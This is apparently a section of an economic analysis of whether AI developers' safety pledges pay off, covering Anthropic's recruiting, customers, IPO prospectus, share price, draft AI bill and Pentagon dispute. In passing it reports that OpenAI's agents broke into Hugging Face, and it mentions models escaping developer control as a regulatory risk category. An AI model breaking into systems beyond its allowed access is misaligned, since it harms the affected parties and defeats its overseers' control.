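Google seems to have kept releasing models. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Google launched four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. That count needs some caution because it comes from a news blog hostile to Amodei's proposals and not from Google. If it is right, the launches suggest that Hassabis's praise for the September essay hadn't visibly slowed Google's products. They can't have been a refusal to match the delay Amodei announced, because all four came before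 his announcement. They also don't rule out a delay to Google's next model, since a company can launch finished models while delaying the next one, and Anthropic also released models that autumn.

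## Who gains from AI pledges: recruits, customers, investors and lawmakers

The competitive gain from a pledge, *s* in the decision rule, has to come from recruits who accept an offer, customers who pay more, investors who value the company more highly, or lawmakers who write rules that suit it. The kind of evidence differs for each group, and most of it comes from Anthropic because it has pledged the most and recently had to disclose its finances.

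### Recruits and staff

The most direct evidence of a hiring gain comes from Amodei, who writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, that many joined because of one of its responsible practices, and that recruits told rival companies which practice had won them over. He thinks people underestimate this effect because nobody organises it, and that it works best for the company in the lead.

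But Amodei runs the company that benefits, and he gives no figures and doesn't name any practice that persuaded someone to join. He also hears mainly from people who accepted. An engineer who chose OpenAI because Anthropic seemed too slow has no reason to tell him. To estimate *s*, one would need to know how many candidates gave up better pay or a better job because of a particular safeguard, and no developer seems to have published such data.

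Departures are easier to observe. Shortly before Amodei's September essay, the scientist Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that the people building AI knew it "could kill us all" within the decade. Hours later, another employee put the chance above 10%. According to TheWrap, these remarks probably helped prompt the essay. If so, Amodei's most important audience may have been his own employees. That would fit the earlier argument that a pledge meant to keep employees needs more substance than one meant for the public.

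The same episode shows that a reputation for safety can hurt a company. Anthropic attracts people who take the danger seriously, and they are also the most likely to resign publicly when they think it is doing too little. Tech Trenches mentions that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has declared that Anthropic is not a safe lab. But counting such resignations wouldn't show which developer is more careful, because a company full of worried staff would have more of them even if it took the most precautions.

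### Customers

There is little sign that customers pay extra for safety. Anthropic explains its sales by saying that individuals try Claude, find it useful and press their employers to adopt it, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Neither explanation depends on safety. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, however, calls safety central to Anthropic's brand and says that an accident with an AI agent could damage business customers' trust. That is plausible, but it would mean that businesses require safety before they consider a supplier, and a company can meet that requirement without charging more.

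The summer of 2026 provides a rough test of how much business customers care about safety. If they cared a lot, we would expect some to have moved to Anthropic after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the company struggled in that quarter relative to OpenAI and others. He blames the products, saying that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

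This is only a rough test, because large customers can't change suppliers in a few weeks and Anthropic had security incidents of its own. A strong preference for safety should still have been visible, but a modest one could easily have been lost among complaints about quality.

Customers pay more for Claude than for the cheapest alternatives. At Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to different AI models, freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text in August, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. These figures can't show whether customers paid extra for Claude's safeguards or its ability, because it differs from those models in both. In the duopoly model adapted from Lambertini and Tampieri, the two products differed only in safety, but the real market doesn't offer such a pair.

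It is easier to see how much revenue comes from releasing models quickly. Anthropic says that more than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If the same share held in the third quarter, when revenue was $16.8 billion, new models brought in about $1 billion a week. A delay wouldn't lose all of that, since many customers would keep paying for the older model. But a company that lost even a tenth of it would have to make up about $100 million a week elsewhere, and nobody has shown that customers who value safety bring in that much.

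### What Anthropic told investors

Misleading investors carries legal risk, so Anthropic's October prospectus for its first public sale of shares, or initial public offering (IPO), deserves more weight than Amodei's essays.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its first page that shareholders' financial interests don't automatically come first. As a public benefit corporation, the company has to balance them against the interests of other people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to profits, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the directors. A shareholder who dislikes a delay can sell but has little chance of stopping it, which makes expressive pledges easier.

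Anthropic sold its IPO shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first suggested, and raised about $81 billion, the most in any IPO on record. So its safety commitments didn't deter investors, but investors might have paid even more for the same company without those commitments.

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These disclosures are weak evidence of caution. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks, and a company that has warned investors of a danger is harder to sue over it.

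Anthropic's statements about the commercial effect of its safety measures are more useful, and they mostly concern disadvantages, such as slower progress than less constrained competitors.

Outsiders disagree about whether investors also see a reputation for safety as an asset. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told TheWrap in September that Anthropic was asking public investors to pay for its "safety credibility", and that Amodei's essay reinforced that credibility. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company.

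If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic didn't expect caution to raise its share price, or it would have emphasized its caution more. His reading has the advantage of drawing on the prospectus, which wasn't available until six weeks after Milanesi spoke. But his conclusion that Anthropic won't slow down on its own is probably too strong, because the company disclosed in the same document that it had postponed training its next model.

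### The shares on 30 November

On the day Amodei published his essay about the delay, Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45, according to WPXI. The company had about 18 billion shares, going by its value of roughly $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so its market value rose by about $260 billion that day. If even a tenth of that came from the announcement, the announcement added about $26 billion, more than three times what the company would take in over six weeks at its third-quarter rate.

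It is impossible to tell whether what Amodei published on 30 November raised Anthropic's share price, because the index provider MSCI added the shares to its main global indexes at the close of trading that day. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds which track an index have to buy whatever joins it, which pushes up the price. Those funds would have bought Anthropic shares that day even if Amodei had published nothing.

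The time of day doesn't cleanly separate the two effects. The shares were up about 7% in the morning, according to Tech Trenches, and index funds tend to buy close to the end of trading. But other traders know the funds are coming and buy earlier to sell to them, so the morning's rise isn't all due to Amodei either. Nor can we subtract a typical index effect, because it varies too much. In July, SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined another index, the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

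The shares were also recovering before the essay appeared. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) gives a low of $73.85 on 25 November. The shares last closed before the announcement at $91.88, 24% higher, and three days after it they gained another 8.3% in one session. Attentive investors had known about the delay itself since October.

Tech Trenches concludes that the market at least "did not read six weeks as a cost". The share price can't establish even this, since heavy buying by index funds could have hidden a small fall. A proper test would compare Anthropic's price in the minutes around publication with the prices of other AI companies and of other shares joining the index that day. Even then, investors may have liked the law that Amodei proposed in the same essay and been indifferent to the delay.

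### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has publicly asked for regulation for years, and it has also increased its lobbying. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). A company that wants a strict law also has to lobby for it, so what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for matters more than how much the company spends.

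In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, and no other agency could halt a model.

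The draft also included federal pre-emption, so it would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not state laws on child safety and civil rights, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. It would have overridden parts of California's law on safety frameworks, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

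Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Amodei published his outline in a November essay, six weeks after the leak.

| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's outline, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may evaluate models | Evaluators that meet official standards | Evaluators that register and certify themselves | Government agencies or evaluators they license |
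| Blocking a model | Stronger emergency powers than in Anthropic's draft | Only a court, at the Commerce Department's request | An agency, if a model passes a threshold without matching safeguards |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Remain, with federal law as a minimum |

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. For example, the court would have to weigh the harm that an order might do to the developer, but not the harm that might result if the model were left alone. He grants that the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on the risks of AI that does AI research.

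Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, replied that the draft put the company's June proposals into legal language and took its thresholds from California law. He wrote that some members of Congress won't vote for a law that leaves the states free to regulate, so a realistic bill has to offer them something. He also promised to revise the wording on pre-emption. Mowshowitz reproduces this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects most of it. He points out that the Hugging Face breach, which frightened the industry, would have fallen below the thresholds.

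Tech Trenches considers the October draft a better guide than the November outline to what Anthropic wants, because the company didn't write the draft for the public. This reasoning has some merit, but a private draft shows what a company would settle for, which may not be what it would prefer. It is also unclear how much of the difference between the two documents is due to the backlash that came between them.

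### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks accused the companies of regulatory capture in September, when he dared them to slow down voluntarily. He had made the same charge in October 2025, when, as the White House's AI adviser, he said Anthropic was spreading fear to get rules that would damage startups. Amodei replied then that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's customers, and that the company had supported a California law that exempts developers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. This is a good answer about startups, but it doesn't cover a company that is already large and wants to catch up with the leaders, which would suffer most according to Tech Trenches. A company with $81 billion from its IPO can afford the overhead of government tests, a resident evaluator and a wait of 60 to 90 days.

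Anthropic's October draft bill would have been a poor way to hurt rivals. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* lists safety frameworks, reports on new models and the reporting of serious incidents among the bill's requirements. California already demands most of these from every large developer, so a national version would hardly raise a competitor's costs. The draft would have replaced state laws that were likely to get stricter with a national law that was hard to tighten. That looks like heading off regulation, which is also self-interested but would benefit OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic.

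The November outline would bind companies more tightly, but Anthropic would be among those it restrained most. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A law that makes it wait two or three months before using each new model for this work would directly delay that plan. Companies behind the frontier would be exempt until they got close to it. In Salop and Scheffman's model, by contrast, a dominant firm wants a rule that burdens smaller firms and leaves its own costs almost unchanged. The outline's details, such as the level of the thresholds, could still favour Anthropic, but nobody has written them yet.

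Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, offers another explanation for the October draft. Compared with the FRONTIER Act, the draft is weakest on the powers to write new rules and to shut a model down in an emergency. Those are the powers a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Bullock still thinks the draft was too weak, but Anthropic did have reason to worry about such a president.

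Meta is a clearer case of a company that accepts voluntary pledges while resisting laws. It signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Accord. It also put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections, which Mowshowitz describes as anti-regulation money, and later took back $25 million. The model of forestalling predicts this combination, although Meta could also believe that voluntary measures work better.

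### When a restriction brings retaliation

Safety pledges don't reliably benefit the companies that make them, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. In February 2026 Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demand that it drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports. Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

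The courts have since disagreed about whether the government was allowed to do this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found the government's actions retaliatory. But a month later a split panel of appeals judges let the designation stand, and Anthropic now wants all of that court's judges to reconsider the ruling. The company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers might delay or decide against buying, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

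Anthropic could bear to lose the contract, which was worth up to $200 million, little more than 1% of what the company took in during the third quarter. The designation was the greater danger because it could put off companies that sell to the government themselves. Nolan also lists nationalisation among the political risks in the prospectus. For this audience, then, *s* was negative. Anthropic kept its limits, although the table of predictions shows that a company looking only for market advantage would drop a restriction if customers left over it.

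Even so, refusing wasn't clearly a sacrifice on balance. Anthropic may have judged that it would lose more by giving in, which might have driven away employees and damaged its reputation for keeping its word. The dispute also didn't visibly hurt sales, since revenue for the first half of 2026 was up 1,300% on the year before. But the company couldn't have known that in February, when the US President was attacking it by name.

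In June the government acted against Anthropic's newest models. Fortune (2026) quoted the cloud analyst David Linthicum predicting that the two sides would make up within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. He expected OpenAI to hesitate before launching its next model, for fear of losing billions to a similar order. A company that had made pledges to win the government's favour would have gained little from them by that summer.

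### Why a benefit doesn't prove the motive

Suppose a pledge brings in recruits worth 4 to a company. In the five-developer example, a company that pledges alone has to make up a loss of 7. If its leaders' convictions are worth 7 to them, they would have pledged anyway, and the recruits are an added benefit. If their convictions are worth only 4, they pledge only because of the recruits. An outsider sees the same pledge and the same recruits in both cases. Whether the recruits led to the pledge depends on what the company would have done if they hadn't cared about it, which nobody observes directly.

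Pledges can last because they benefit companies, even if nobody intended the benefit. If investors and engineers prefer companies that make pledges, those companies will grow, whatever their founders' motives. After some years, most of the large developers would have profitable pledges, and it would look as though they had all planned to profit from them.

Better evidence of a company's motives comes from cases where its convictions and interests conflict. It might maintain a safeguard that no audience can see, impose a restriction that offends a powerful customer, or lobby for a rule that would burden it more than its rivals. The limits on military use are the best example so far of the second. A law on waiting periods could become an example of the third if Anthropic still supports it once the law has thresholds and penalties.

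Documents written before a company decided to make a pledge would also help show its motives. A forecast of how many recruits or customers the pledge would bring, or a board paper that recommended it despite a bad forecast, would be better evidence than any later essay. Companies rarely publish such documents, but the states suing OpenAI may obtain some, and an evaluator with an employee's access could come across others.

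Anthropic faces an early test in January 2027, when it has to decide whether its safety work is good enough to start training. By then index funds will have bought its shares, and the headlines about the first delay will be two months old. A second delay would attract much less attention than the first and would probably lose the company more money, because most of its revenue comes from its newest models.
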